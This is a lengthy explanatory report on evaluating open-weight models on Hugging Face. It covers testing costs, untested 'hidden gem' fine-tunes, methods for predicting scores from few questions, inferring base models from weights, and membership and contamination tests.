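The $1,000 assumption is close to the median of $800 for eight of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks. Ten dollars would pay for six static benchmarks at Batzner and colleagues' highest estimate, or for four hours on an H100 processor at the $2.50 an hour that Hugging Face's article uses. Ten dollars is too little for reasoning models. At the $430 that Artificial Analysis spent on each reasoning model, testing 44,000 models would cost $19 million, but few of them are likely to be large reasoning models, and many are not language models.

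Cost is a convincing reason not to test the whole hub with agents. Doing so would cost $2.96 billion, almost a quarter of what Nvidia agreed to pay for Hugging Face, and most of the money would go to models that hardly anyone uses. Testing only the most downloaded models would cost $44 million, which is still beyond academic budgets. That figure covers one run of each test, and eight runs would cost about $350 million.

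Cost does not convincingly explain why popular models lack scores on static tests. The $440,000 bill is not much more than the $221,000 to $368,000 that Batzner and colleagues estimate it would cost, at mid-range or high prices, to reproduce the results they have already collected. Yet only about half of the 44,000 models would have any score even if they included every model in Every Eval Ever. The true share must be lower because that collection includes closed models and duplicates.

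Testing new models as they appear would also be affordable. The hub has recently grown by about 2,500 models a day, and running static tests on all of them would cost $25,000 a day, or about $9 million a year. If 1.5% of them became popular, testing only those would cost about $140,000 a year, though testers would have to wait to see which models became popular.

Staff time could cost more than computing. If each model needed ten minutes of an engineer's time, 44,000 models would take about 7,300 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. All 2.96 million would take almost 250 years. Automation would help with ordinary models, but not with those that need special code or have a faulty configuration.

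The high price of testing closed models can even work in favour of open-weight ones. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on work tasks and left out some expensive frontier models to save money. Three of the ten have open weights: gpt-oss-120b, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The run that Kapoor and colleagues skipped was also for a closed model. DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $0.04 per task and its leading closed rivals cost 20 to 45 times as much, so a tester with a limited budget has a reason to include it.

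### Other reasons that models go untested

Duplicates and broken uploads make the gap look larger than it is. Testing an exact copy of a model would add no information. A quantized version needs its own test because lower precision can change the model's answers, but one test can cover all identical copies made with the same method and precision. Other repositories contain models that can't run, or only an adapter that needs the right base model. Nobody has published a count of how many distinct, working language models remain after removing these, so the cost of testing all 2.96 million is an upper limit.

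When a company offers a model online, a tester can send it questions and pay only for the tokens. Many models have no hosted version, so the tester has to rent suitable processors, download the weights and get the software working. Epoch AI tested Databricks' DBRX through the hosting company Together, but ran DeepSeek's older 67-billion-parameter model with vLLM, a program that users can run on their own processors. Hosting companies also stop offering old models, so testing can become harder as a model ages.

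Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers of hosted models changed a model's weights without notice, and that one service could supply different quantized versions under the same name. Faults can also affect published scores. When Batzner and colleagues repeated some of HELM's tests, they found that the official answers from Pythia, a fully open model, were blank on one reasoning benchmark and had received scores of zero. The model answered when they ran it on their own computers, and got some questions right.

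Low demand probably explains most of the missing scores on the hub as a whole. About 2.9 million repositories share 0.8% of downloads, and few people would look up scores for models that are so rarely downloaded. But low demand can't explain the gaps among the 44,000 most downloaded. Some of these are embedding models and classifiers, to which chatbot leaderboard scores don't apply. The remaining popular language models clearly have users who could benefit from scores.

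Weak incentives better explain these gaps in testing. Whoever pays for a test gets only a small part of the benefit, since everyone can read the result once it is public. Batzner and colleagues make the same point about shared systems for storing and comparing results, which everyone needs but no single organisation has enough reason to build. Developers have a reason to test their own models before release, but they can choose benchmarks on which those models do well. Someone who uploads a fine-tuned model for free gains little from testing it carefully and may lose users if the scores are poor.

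Incentives also influence who funds independent tests. Kapoor and colleagues received grants from charities and university programmes, and OpenAI gave them free use of its models. Only two of the nine models they tested, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, had open weights. Free access makes it cheaper to test a large company's models than to rent processors to test an obscure one, though it isn't evidence that the results were biased.

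Finally, some **results are never shared**. Hugging Face's article describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run much the same tests. They often publish only a final percentage, without the individual answers others would need to build on the work. Using each result from the expensive benchmarks twice would halve their cost. The article claims this would save more money than all the methods for shortening benchmarks combined, but its own figures don't support that, since it reports that choosing fewer agent tasks can cut the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

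Unlike shorter tests, sharing results saves money without discarding any tasks. Nobody outside the companies can count their private tests, so the number of additional models that would gain a score is unknown. Public results are heavily concentrated on a few companies' models. If private results follow the same pattern, publishing them would mostly add detail about models that already have scores, and someone would still need to test a community fine-tune with thousands of users.

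## Experiments on models without published scores

Most models without a published score are derivatives that few people download. Some researchers have tested such models on standard benchmarks. Others have estimated the missing scores from a few answers or from other models' existing scores.

### Testing little-used derivatives

*Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) tested 2,026 models from four families: Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each family consists of a base model and its derivatives, so the models being compared need about the same computing power to run. The researchers chose up to 400 fine-tunes and 400 adapters per family, taking the 300 most popular of each type and 100 at random. Many then failed to download or run, for example because some of the weights were missing.

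The questions came from RouterBench, which Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024) assembled from existing public datasets. Kahana and colleagues drew 2,500 questions at random, divided equally among school science (ARC-Challenge), common sense (Winogrande), general knowledge (MMLU), short Python programs (MBPP) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K).

The paper defines a hidden gem as a model that is outside the most downloaded 1% of its family, is in the top 1% by score, and outscores every model in the most downloaded 1%. The download condition is easy to meet. In a sample of 479 models, the top 1% is about five, so the sixth most downloaded could count as hidden.

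All four families had a gem on every test. The table gives the scores in percent for mathematics and for the five tests combined.

| Family | Best popular model, maths | Gem, maths | Best popular model, combined | Gem, combined | Random model, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 83.5 | 89.0 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7 | 92.1 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 59.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.6 | 80.7 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 43.1 |
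| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 96.0 | 71.3 | 74.7 | 60.1 |

The Qwen 3B gem for mathematics nearly matches the best popular Qwen 7B model, which has more than twice as many parameters. A user who only needs help with arithmetic could therefore save more than half the computing by finding the smaller model.

A model picked at random from one of these families scores 11 to 18 points below the best popular one (last column of the table). In the Llama family, the best popular model ranked about 41st of 617, and in the Qwen 7B family about 30th of 650. The Mistral family was the only one in which many derivatives (about a fifth) beat the best popular model. Kahana and colleagues correctly conclude that users have not found the best models, but downloading the official release is still a good choice for someone with no time to run tests. The gap of 11 to 18 points also means that people shouldn't quote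 a base model's score for an untested derivative.

The researchers then checked whether users could have found the gems by reading their pages. There were 24 gems, one per family for each of the five tests and the combined score. Nineteen had no performance figures and three had figures only for Southeast Asian languages, so 22 of the 24 (92%) lacked relevant documentation.

One of those two is the Llama derivative that scored 96.0%. It is an official mathematics fine-tune from Nvidia, which published the model's score on the same benchmark. In the paper's best-known result, therefore, users passed over a documented model from a famous company, and better documentation would not have been enough to make it popular. The other documented gem had published results for the programming language Fortran but won on Python, so a search for a Python model might not have turned it up.

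### Luck and memorised questions

The best of hundreds of noisy scores usually overstates the model's ability. A model that can answer 83.2% of all grade-school mathematics problems would have a standard error of √(0.832 × 0.168 / 500), or about 1.7 percentage points, on a sample of 500. Kahana and colleagues also ran each model with and without its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a question) and kept the better score for each task, which gave the 617 Llama models 1,234 chances per task to score high by luck.

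If all the models were exactly as good as the popular model, the highest of 1,234 independent scores would be about 3.3 standard errors above the average, or 88.7%, so luck can't explain a score of 96.0%. By the same calculation, all six gains in the Mistral family and four of the six in the Llama family are too large to be luck, but almost all of the twelve Qwen gains could be.

This calculation overstates the role of luck, because most derivatives are clearly worse than the popular model and all the models answered the same questions. Some of the Qwen gains may therefore be real. Still, a lead of 1.1 points for the best of several hundred models is very weak evidence that it is better than the popular one. Retesting each winner on new questions would show with little effort whether its lead is real, but the paper reports no such test.

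Training on similar questions is a more serious explanation for the large gains. All five datasets had been public for years when people made these fine-tunes. A developer could have trained on the test questions deliberately, or used a dataset that someone else had copied them into. GSM8K also includes thousands of training problems in the same style as its test problems. Kahana and colleagues say that they sampled their questions at random, but they do not say whether the mathematics problems came from the training set or the test set.

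Practising on similar problems is legitimate and can make a model more useful to people who need to solve such problems. Memorising the answers raises the score just as much but doesn't help those people. Practice probably caused much of the gain for a mathematics model from Nvidia.

The length limits could also have favoured some models. The researchers allowed 512 tokens for a program or a mathematics answer and 50 for the other questions. A model that writes out long working could run out of tokens before reaching an answer, and so score lower than an equally able fine-tune that writes more briefly.

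To make the comparison fair, Kahana and colleagues gave all models the same questions, compared them only within families, tried both prompt settings, and had each model always choose its most probable next token so that a rerun would give the same answer. None of these steps rules out memorisation. The study is good evidence that some little-used models score much higher than popular ones on these benchmarks, but weaker evidence that they would do as well on new problems.

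### Finding the best model with few questions

Asking 2,026 models 2,500 questions each takes about 5 million answers, or 10 million with both prompt settings. Kahana and colleagues therefore designed a search that asks poor models few questions. They adapted an existing algorithm, sequential halving, which tests all candidates briefly, drops the worse half, and repeats with more questions for those that remain.

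The main change is a much stricter first round. Most derivatives score more than 10 points below the best in their family, so a short test is enough to reject them. The search uses about 60% of its budget on the first round and keeps only 100 models. Each later round halves the number of models and roughly doubles the number of questions.

The table applies the paper's schedule to an example family of 800 models, with an average budget of 50 questions per model. It treats the schedule's question counts as running totals.

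| Round | Models still in the search | Questions each has answered by the end of the round | New answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 30 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 75 | 4,500 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 3,750 |
| 4 | 25 | 300 | 3,750 |
| 5 | 12 | 600 | 3,600 |

The total is 39,600 answers, against 2 million for asking all 800 models every question, so the search is about 50 times cheaper.

Thirty questions are too few to identify the best model. A model with a true accuracy of 74% gets about 22 of 30 right on average, and one with 60% gets 18, but either count can easily be off by two or three. Keeping 100 models makes it unlikely that the first round eliminates a very good one.

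In each round, all the surviving models answer the same questions, so that no model gets an easier set than another. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 74% and 70%, and that exactly one of them is right on a fifth of questions. If each answers its own set of 30 questions, the measured gap has a standard error of about 12 points. If both answer the same 30, the standard error falls to about 8 points.

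The researchers ran the search 100 times on each family. With 50 questions per model, the average rank of the model it chose was between 1.6 and 3.6, depending on the family. On the same budget, ordinary sequential halving did much worse, with average ranks from 7.7 to 41. The early cut accounts for most of the improvement. Sharing questions made no clear difference at ten questions per model, but helped in all four families at 50.

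The chosen models beat the best popular ones by an average of about 4.5 points. Most of that comes from the Mistral family, which gained 13.9 points. The other three families gained between 0.7 and 2.3 points, which is modest given the work of downloading and running hundreds of models. The search reduces the number of questions, but it still requires getting every model working.

### Popularity and performance among sentiment models

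In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler type of model, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral. In August 2024 they found 1,207 of these on Hugging Face and tested the 500 most downloaded. The top 100 had more than 99.99% of all the downloads, so the other 400 were barely used.

The researchers ran the models on tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news, and divided the test items by difficulty. They compared each model's rank by downloads with its rank by performance, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. For models tested as downloaded, the statistically significant correlations were between 0.20 and 0.27. After the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same data, the correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.21. The models performed poorly on a new set of Reddit posts that none of them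 had seen, and the correlation between performance and popularity was again weak.

Downloads are thus a poor guide to which sentiment model scores best on a given test. But the choice of tests may explain part of the mismatch. The paper's examples of overrated models include *german-sentiment-bert*, which ranked 12th by downloads and 266th by performance on the easier tweets. Judging by its name, the model is meant for German, but the tweets are in English, so people who downloaded it to classify German text may have chosen well.

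Four annotators also checked 39 items on each model card. About 80% of the models lacked detailed information on the model, its training and its evaluation, and only about 15% disclosed their training datasets. Well-documented models tended to be popular, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that popular models have longer cards.

According to Kadasi and colleagues, about 88% of model authors overstated their models' performance. This figure probably covers only the models with published scores, not all 500, because the others had no score to overstate. A developer can overstate a score without being dishonest, by reporting an accurate result on data that resembles the training data. The same model might then do worse on somebody else's tweets. Whether or not the developer was honest, the score on a model card is likely to be higher than the one the model would get on a user's own data.

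### Estimating a full score from 100 questions

Testers can save money on each model by asking fewer questions. The simplest way to choose the questions is at random. If a model's true accuracy is 65%, an estimate from 100 random questions is off by about 4 percentage points on average.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, halved that error with item response theory, a method that designers of school and university entrance exams use to compare people who answered different questions. The method gives each model an ability θ and each question two numbers, β for its difficulty and α for how strongly ability affects the result. The probability of a correct answer is

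p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αθ − β)).

If a question has α = 1.5 and β = 0.5, a model with ability 1 has a 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73%, chance of answering correctly, and a model with ability 0 has a 38% chance. If the question were harder, with β = 3, the stronger model's chance would fall to 18%. The researchers' version gives each model several abilities, so it can be good at law and bad at physics, and αθ becomes a sum over those abilities.

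To estimate α and β for each question, the researchers used the published answers of 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, three-quarters of them for fitting and the rest for testing. A clustering program then sorted MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions into 100 groups with similar values of α and β, and picked the most typical question from each. Each chosen question is weighted by its group's share of the benchmark, so a question representing a group of 280 counts for 2% of the score.

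A new model answers only the 100 chosen questions. The software estimates the model's abilities from those answers, then uses the formula to predict how it would do on the other 13,900. Suppose the model gets 70 of the 100 right and its average predicted probability of answering the rest correctly is 66%. Its estimated overall score is then (70 + 0.66 × 13,900)/14,000, or 66.0%.

That figure depends almost entirely on the formula, which may not fit the model well. The researchers therefore average it with the weighted score on the 100 questions, which is noisier but doesn't depend on the formula. If the weighted score is 70% and gets 40% of the weight, the final estimate is 67.6%. The weights in this average depend on how large the formula's errors were for models with known scores.

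For recent models, the estimated MMLU scores were off by 1.9 points on average. In a separate test on 99 randomly chosen models, the error was almost never above 4 points. These estimates used 140 times fewer questions than the full benchmark. For the whole leaderboard, 180 of the 29,000 questions were enough to estimate scores with an average error of about 2 points.

The test most relevant to derivatives used 40 models fine-tuned for specific subjects such as code, biology or finance. Such models can be unusually good in one area and unusually bad in others. The error with item response theory rose only slightly on these models. A simpler method, which chose questions based only on which earlier models had answered them correctly, became much less accurate.

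In an earlier project, Perlitz and colleagues shortened a whole suite of tests, Stanford's HELM, instead of a single benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) report in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that the shortened version, Flash-HELM, cut the computing by a factor of 100 with little effect on the reliability of the rankings. Perlitz and colleagues found that HELM needed its variety of datasets but far fewer questions in each.

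### Filling in a table of scores

Other methods predict a score on a benchmark the model has never been tested on. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks from public sources, mainly developers' announcements and independent leaderboards. The table had 2,604 scores, which filled 23.3% of the cells, and their software, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores.

Suppose model A scores 60% on benchmark X and 40% on benchmark Y, while model B scores 70% on X and has no score on Y. To predict B's score on Y, BenchPress first converts each percentage score s into ln(s/(100 − s)), so that a gain from 95% to 98% counts for more than one from 50% to 53%. On this scale, A scores 0.41 on X and −0.41 on Y, so Y is harder by 0.81 (calculated from the unrounded scores). Subtracting 0.81 from B's score of 0.85 on X gives a prediction of 0.04 on Y, which converts back to 51%.

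With a larger table, the software can also learn that some models are better at certain kinds of task than their general level suggests. For model *m* and benchmark *b*, on the converted scale,

prediction = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂).

The two u's describe the model, and the two v's describe the benchmark. The software starts with random values and adjusts them until the predictions fit the known scores as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. Two pairs gave the most accurate predictions of hidden scores. In the completed table, one pattern of variation between models corresponds to general ability. Another separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search.

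Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted the hidden ones with a median error of 4.6 points. This is a good result, since they note that changing the testing software alone can shift a score by more than 5 points. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least 5 points, the predictions ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time.

The researchers also simulated the release of new models. They took 27 models, trained the software only on older ones, and revealed a few of each new model's scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. However, they counted the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 known scores and ten are revealed, 40% of the errors are automatically zero, so the median of 2.6 understates the error of the real predictions. Their claim that scores on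 five well-chosen benchmarks are enough to predict the other scores to within 3.93 points has the same problem.

Errors are much larger when fewer results are available. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the part of Every Eval Ever that keeps models' individual answers. That part covers 165 models and 36 benchmarks, but only 15% of the possible model-benchmark pairs have results, and 59% of pairs of models share no benchmark.

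The method uses the text of the answers as well as the scores. Software turns each question and each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two models count as similar if they give similar answers to similar questions, even if they never answered the same question. The software then predicts a missing score from the scores of similar models.

The researchers tested this on sets of results with fewer missing scores, where they could hide some scores and check the predictions against them. The table gives the predictions' average error, in percentage points, for a benchmark the model has not been tested on.

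| Available results | 16 benchmarks from Every Eval Ever | 18 tasks from HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the benchmarks, all models (45 and 93) | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| Half of the benchmarks, ten models | 8.1 | 12.0 |
| A fifth of the benchmarks, ten models | 10.8 | 17.1 |

Filling in the table from scores alone gave errors of 14.4 and 20.8 points in the sparsest case, so the answers do add useful information. But an error of 10 to 17 points is still larger than most of the gains that Kahana and colleagues found. Predictions that rough could be used to distinguish a strong model from a broken one, but not to identify a hidden gem.

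Estimates improve a great deal when they use a few of the model's own answers. With answers to eight questions from each benchmark in Every Eval Ever, the average error fell to 6.0 points, or 5.0 when the researchers combined several methods. The raw score on those eight questions was off by 8.1 points. For an untested model, a short test is therefore a better use of effort than a more elaborate prediction.

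Predicting a score without running the model is even less accurate. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could predict the score that GPT-4 or GPT-4o had received on a benchmark from a description that left out its name and any results. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the best predictor, with an average error of 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 on those from 2025. Always guessing the average score gave errors of 21.4 and 23.0. Seven doctoral students who tried a smaller set were off by 19.6 points.

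GPT-5 was better at ranking than at predicting scores, so its predictions could help a researcher decide which of several planned benchmarks would be harder. They wouldn't help someone choose between untested models, because the descriptions cover benchmarks rather than models, and the two models being scored are famous. A predictor has no reputation to draw on for an obscure fine-tune, and a related experiment by Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggests that this matters. GPT-5.5's median error in predicting missing scores was 3.5 points when it saw the real names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 when the researchers hid them.

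### Where the estimates fail

All of these methods assume that a new model resembles models with known results. This is reasonable for a light fine-tune of Llama, but not for a new model family with a different design or much greater ability. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that their method's errors would grow if a model failed easy questions while answering hard ones.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested a severe version of this problem. Several methods learned from the weaker half of a set of models, or from the bottom 70%, and then estimated the scores of the top 30%. All but one were less accurate than the plain average on a random sample of questions, although the item response method from *tinyBenchmarks* did better than most. The exception, AIPW, uses the new model's answers to correct its predictions, but its advantage over random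 sampling was within the margin of error.

Maia Polo and colleagues found good accuracy on newer models, but those models were only weeks newer and not necessarily stronger than all earlier ones. A tester who suspects that a release is a large advance, which is when an accurate score matters most, should therefore choose questions at random and use more of them.

In BenchPress, the error varied about 40-fold across models and was larger for those with low scores, few known results or no close match in the table. BenchPress included only models with at least 15 known scores, which excluded more than half of the original 188. The 4.6-point error therefore describes well-covered models, about half of them closed, and may not hold for a community fine-tune with one score or none.

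A short test can accurately predict a contaminated model's benchmark score but still overstate its ability. Suppose a model would get 60% of a benchmark's questions right without having seen them before, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. Its full score would be 20% plus 60% of the remaining 80%, or 68%. A fair sample of 100 questions would contain about 20 memorised ones, so it would also give an estimate close to 68%, about 8 points above the model's ability.

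A published short test creates a further risk, because a developer could train a model to answer nearly all of those 100 questions correctly. The software would then predict an excellent score on all 14,000, even if the model's real score had hardly changed. Testers can avoid this by drawing a new sample each time. In a table like BenchPress's, one inflated score would also raise the predictions for benchmarks the model hadn't memorised. None of these studies measured how large such errors are in practice. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that running a benchmark can show whether a model has seen the questions before, which a predicted score cannot.

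Agent benchmarks are harder to predict because the result depends on the scaffold as well as the model. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, in which the same model's score varied by up to 30 percentage points between scaffolds. Agent benchmarks also have few test takers. The same paper cites a warning that 30 test takers are too few for item response theory to estimate the properties of the questions well, whereas Maia Polo and colleagues had data from almost 400 models.

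*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* compared 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Predicted scores became less accurate when the scaffold changed, but the predicted ranking of the agents remained reliable. The paper recommends running only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, which reduces the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. Tasks that nearly all or almost no agents can solve do little to separate them. The method suits a leaderboard, but a safety tester couldn't use it to determine whether an agent can complete a particular dangerous task.

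*Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats an agent's ability as the sum of one number for the model and one for the scaffold. The method can therefore estimate how a model would do with scaffold Q if that model has run with scaffold P and another model has run with both. On coding benchmarks, its predictions for new pairings came close to the best the method could achieve. But it needs earlier results for both the model and the scaffold on the same benchmark. If nobody has run an open-weight model as an agent, someone must run it on at least a few tasks before the method can make predictions specific to that model.

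## Inferring undisclosed training history from the model itself

Fewer than a third of model pages on Hugging Face name a base model, and far fewer name a training dataset. Outsiders can often identify an undisclosed base model by examining a model's weights, but they can rarely tell whether a particular text was in the training data.

### Finding a model's parent from its weights

Training starts from random weights, so the corresponding weights of two separately trained models are unrelated, even if the models behave alike. Fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay much closer to those of its base model than to those of an unrelated model of the same shape.

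Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, used this fact to rebuild family trees. For each pair of models *i* and *j*, they computed

D = Σₖ (wᵢₖ − wⱼₖ)²

where wᵢₖ is the *k*-th weight of model *i*. Clustering the models by distance sorts them into families, and a model's parent should be among its nearest neighbours.

The distance between two models doesn't show which came first, because it is the same in both directions. An earlier method, MoTHer, used the weights' kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, to guess the order. Horwitz and colleagues used upload dates instead. In more than 400,000 documented pairs, the parent appeared on the hub before its child 99.73% of the time. Dates can't show the order of two models from before March 2022, because all models from that period have the same recorded creation date.

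A model's nearest neighbour is not always its parent. If someone fine-tunes a model twice with slightly different settings, the two results can be closer to each other than to their parent. An exact copy of a base model is as close to every derivative as the original is. The method therefore also uses rules based on how people use the hub. One rule treats copies and quantized versions as having no children, which is true of 99.41% of quantized models. Another identifies successive checkpoints from one training run, which tend to be close in both weights and time. For these checkpoints, the method picks the nearest earlier model as the parent; otherwise, it picks the oldest of the five nearest models.

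The table gives the percentage of parents that each method identified correctly.

| Family | Horwitz and colleagues | MoTHer | Always guessing the most common parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78.9 | 32.8 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80.4 | 19.3 | 25.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 85.1 | 50.5 | 36.8 |

Much of the accuracy comes from the rules. Without the rule about quantized versions, accuracy for Llama falls from 80.4% to 36.6%. The method also reads merged models' parents from their model cards where it can. All the test models had recorded parents, so accuracy could be lower for undocumented models, the ones that need the method.

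Horwitz and colleagues propose using such links to build a Model Atlas, a graph of all public models with arrows from base models to derivatives. Researchers could then fill in a model's missing details from its relatives. In a trial on 17,500 relatives of Mistral-7B, only 300 had a known score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Predicting a model's score from the average of its five nearest scored relatives gave a mean error of 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for a guess that ignored the graph. Copying the most common licence among a model's siblings matched the licence recorded by the uploader 85% of the time, though the recorded licence may not be valid.

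Information about training data could pass down the graph in the same way, because a derivative inherits what its ancestors learned. Errors would pass down too. If each link has an 80% chance of being correct and errors are independent, all three links in a chain are correct only about half the time.

### Checking a model against known bases

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares one model with 37 well-known base models. The tool samples weights at the same positions in every model, so it reads 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the full 15 GB. It combines four measurements into a probability. The simplest is the cosine similarity of the sampled weights, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional and about 0 if they are unrelated. A quantized copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model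 of the same shape.

The tool reports a match only if the probability is at least 90%. In a test on 13 models whose publishers had documented their parentage, it picked the right parent from eight candidates every time, and none of 107 pairings with a wrong parent reached the threshold. But the test was small, and zero errors in 107 is compatible with a true false-match rate of up to about 3%. Even at 1%, comparing a model with 37 bases would produce at least one false match in about three scans out of ten, if the errors were independent.

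Weights can also reveal the recipe for a merge. Most merging methods take roughly a weighted average of the parents, so the merged model's sampled weights *y* satisfy

y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

where x₀ is the shared base model, x₁ and x₂ are fine-tuned parents, and each β is a parent's share. Subtracting the base is necessary because the parents are almost identical apart from their fine-tuning. With hundreds of thousands of sampled weights and only a few unknown shares, a standard least-squares fit finds the βs. The maker of Monarch-7B published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, the user has to supply the right candidates. In another case, a list with grandparents but without the true parent led the tool to give one grandparent a share of 0.44, which was not part of any recipe.

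The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its developer made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Developers can also hide a model's origin deliberately, by reordering or rotating the weights in ways that don't change its behaviour. These changes defeat three of the four measurements.

Comparing weights can't detect distillation, because a model can learn from another's outputs without using any of its weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a measure that perfectly separated descendants from both independent and distilled models on small benchmarks. By this measure, a distilled model looks unrelated to its teacher. In July 2026, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for American claims that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Kimi K3's published weights could not have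 settled whether those claims were true.

A model's outputs can reflect both the base model it was built from and the teacher model whose outputs it was trained on, which makes them hard to interpret. *TokenPrint* (2026) tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and, for each one, ranked 33 other models by how similar their outputs were to its own. The true base was always in the top two but came first only once. For one of the five, the closest match was another R1 distillation with a different base.

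*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) infers which models descend from which, also without using their weights. A fine-tuned model assigns high probability to the examples it learned from, and so do models derived from it. If model B fits A's fine-tuning examples unusually well but A doesn't fit B's, B probably descends from A. The method outperformed its competitors on a benchmark of 25 family trees. However, it requires suitable examples, which are hard to get when the developer hasn't described its data.

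### Reading the card instead

The simplest way to find a derivative model's base model is often to look for its name on the derivative's page. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (Podstawski, 2026) examined HuggingBench, which includes 2,055 cases in which software has to name a derivative's base model. The best published method, TransE, uses a graph of recorded links between models, datasets, users and other items. It gives each item a position so that each type of link corresponds to a fixed step, then looks for the base model by taking the matching step from the derivative's position.

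The score is the average of 1/rank, so a method gets 1 for putting the right base first and 0.5 for putting it second. TransE scored 0.559 in the original study and 0.549 when Podstawski repeated it. A program that listed the model names in the card in order of appearance scored 0.542, but it put the right base first in 54.2% of cases, compared with 44.2% for TransE.

Ranking the names in the card first and TransE's guesses after them raised the score to 0.831. The card accounted for 0.542 of that, so the combined method must have averaged about 0.63 on the 46% of models whose cards didn't name the base. Recorded links can therefore help identify the base model when the card omits it. But a model with no card probably has few recorded links too, so TransE would have little data from which to infer the base.

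A wrong card is a harder problem. The benchmark takes its correct answers from the hub's own records, so if an uploader gives the same false base model in the card and the metadata, a method that repeats it is scored as correct. The card is a good place to start, but comparing weights can test its accuracy without depending on the uploader. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool flags a model when its weights are strongly inconsistent with the parentage listed on its page.

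### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Training a model on a text makes the model assign it a higher probability, so a text that the model predicts unusually well may have been in its training data. The simplest membership test scores a text by its loss, which is the average of −log p(token | preceding tokens) over the whole text. Pretraining reduces this same quantity. But a good model also predicts simple, repetitive text well, even if it wasn't trained on it. The Zlib method corrects for this by comparing the loss with the size of the text after file compression.

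Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 methods on Ai2's OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. The researchers compared texts from that data with unseen texts from the same sources, matching the two groups on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. They discarded unseen texts that overlapped heavily with the training data.

The best methods, including Zlib, averaged an AUC of only 0.68. AUC is the probability that a method rates a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random unseen text, so guessing gives 0.5. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, a method with an AUC of 0.68 that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen texts would catch only about 16% of training texts.

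The results depended heavily on the type of text. Methods with an overall AUC of at least 0.60 averaged 0.62 on general web pages, 0.50 on academic papers and 0.88 on GSM8K's mathematics problems. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the five best methods averaged 0.97 on GSM8K. Mathematical content doesn't explain the high GSM8K scores, because posts from a mathematics forum averaged only 0.61. The tests work well on problems from purpose-built mathematics datasets but poorly on the books, articles and web pages that matter most in copyright disputes.

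### Tests that detect dates or style

Many earlier studies reported better results because their two groups of texts differed in ways other than whether the model had trained on them. One common benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia text from before 2017 as training examples and text from after 2023 as unseen examples, so a program could do well by recognising recent events. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CheckMIABench* that "blind" methods, which never use the model, have outperformed published membership tests on the same benchmarks.

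Shi and colleagues checked their own data with a blind classifier that used only which words each text contained, and its AUC was within 0.02 of chance. When they removed the matching, scores changed by as much as 0.42, some up and some down. On one set of mathematical web pages, the plain loss test's score rose by 0.29 and Zlib's fell by 0.31. Differences in date or style can therefore hide real membership as well as create false signs of it.

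Wang and colleagues solve this by comparing texts that a model saw before a given checkpoint with texts it saw afterwards, since both come from the same data. This requires public data and checkpoints, so outsiders can measure the tests' error rates this way only on models whose data they can already search. For a model like Qwen3.8-27B, they have to assume that the error rates are similar.

### Detecting contamination

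A contamination test is a membership test applied to benchmark questions. The GSM8K results suggest that loss-based tests can work well for some benchmarks. Such tests could, for example, help show whether the little-used mathematics models that beat popular ones were trained on the test questions.

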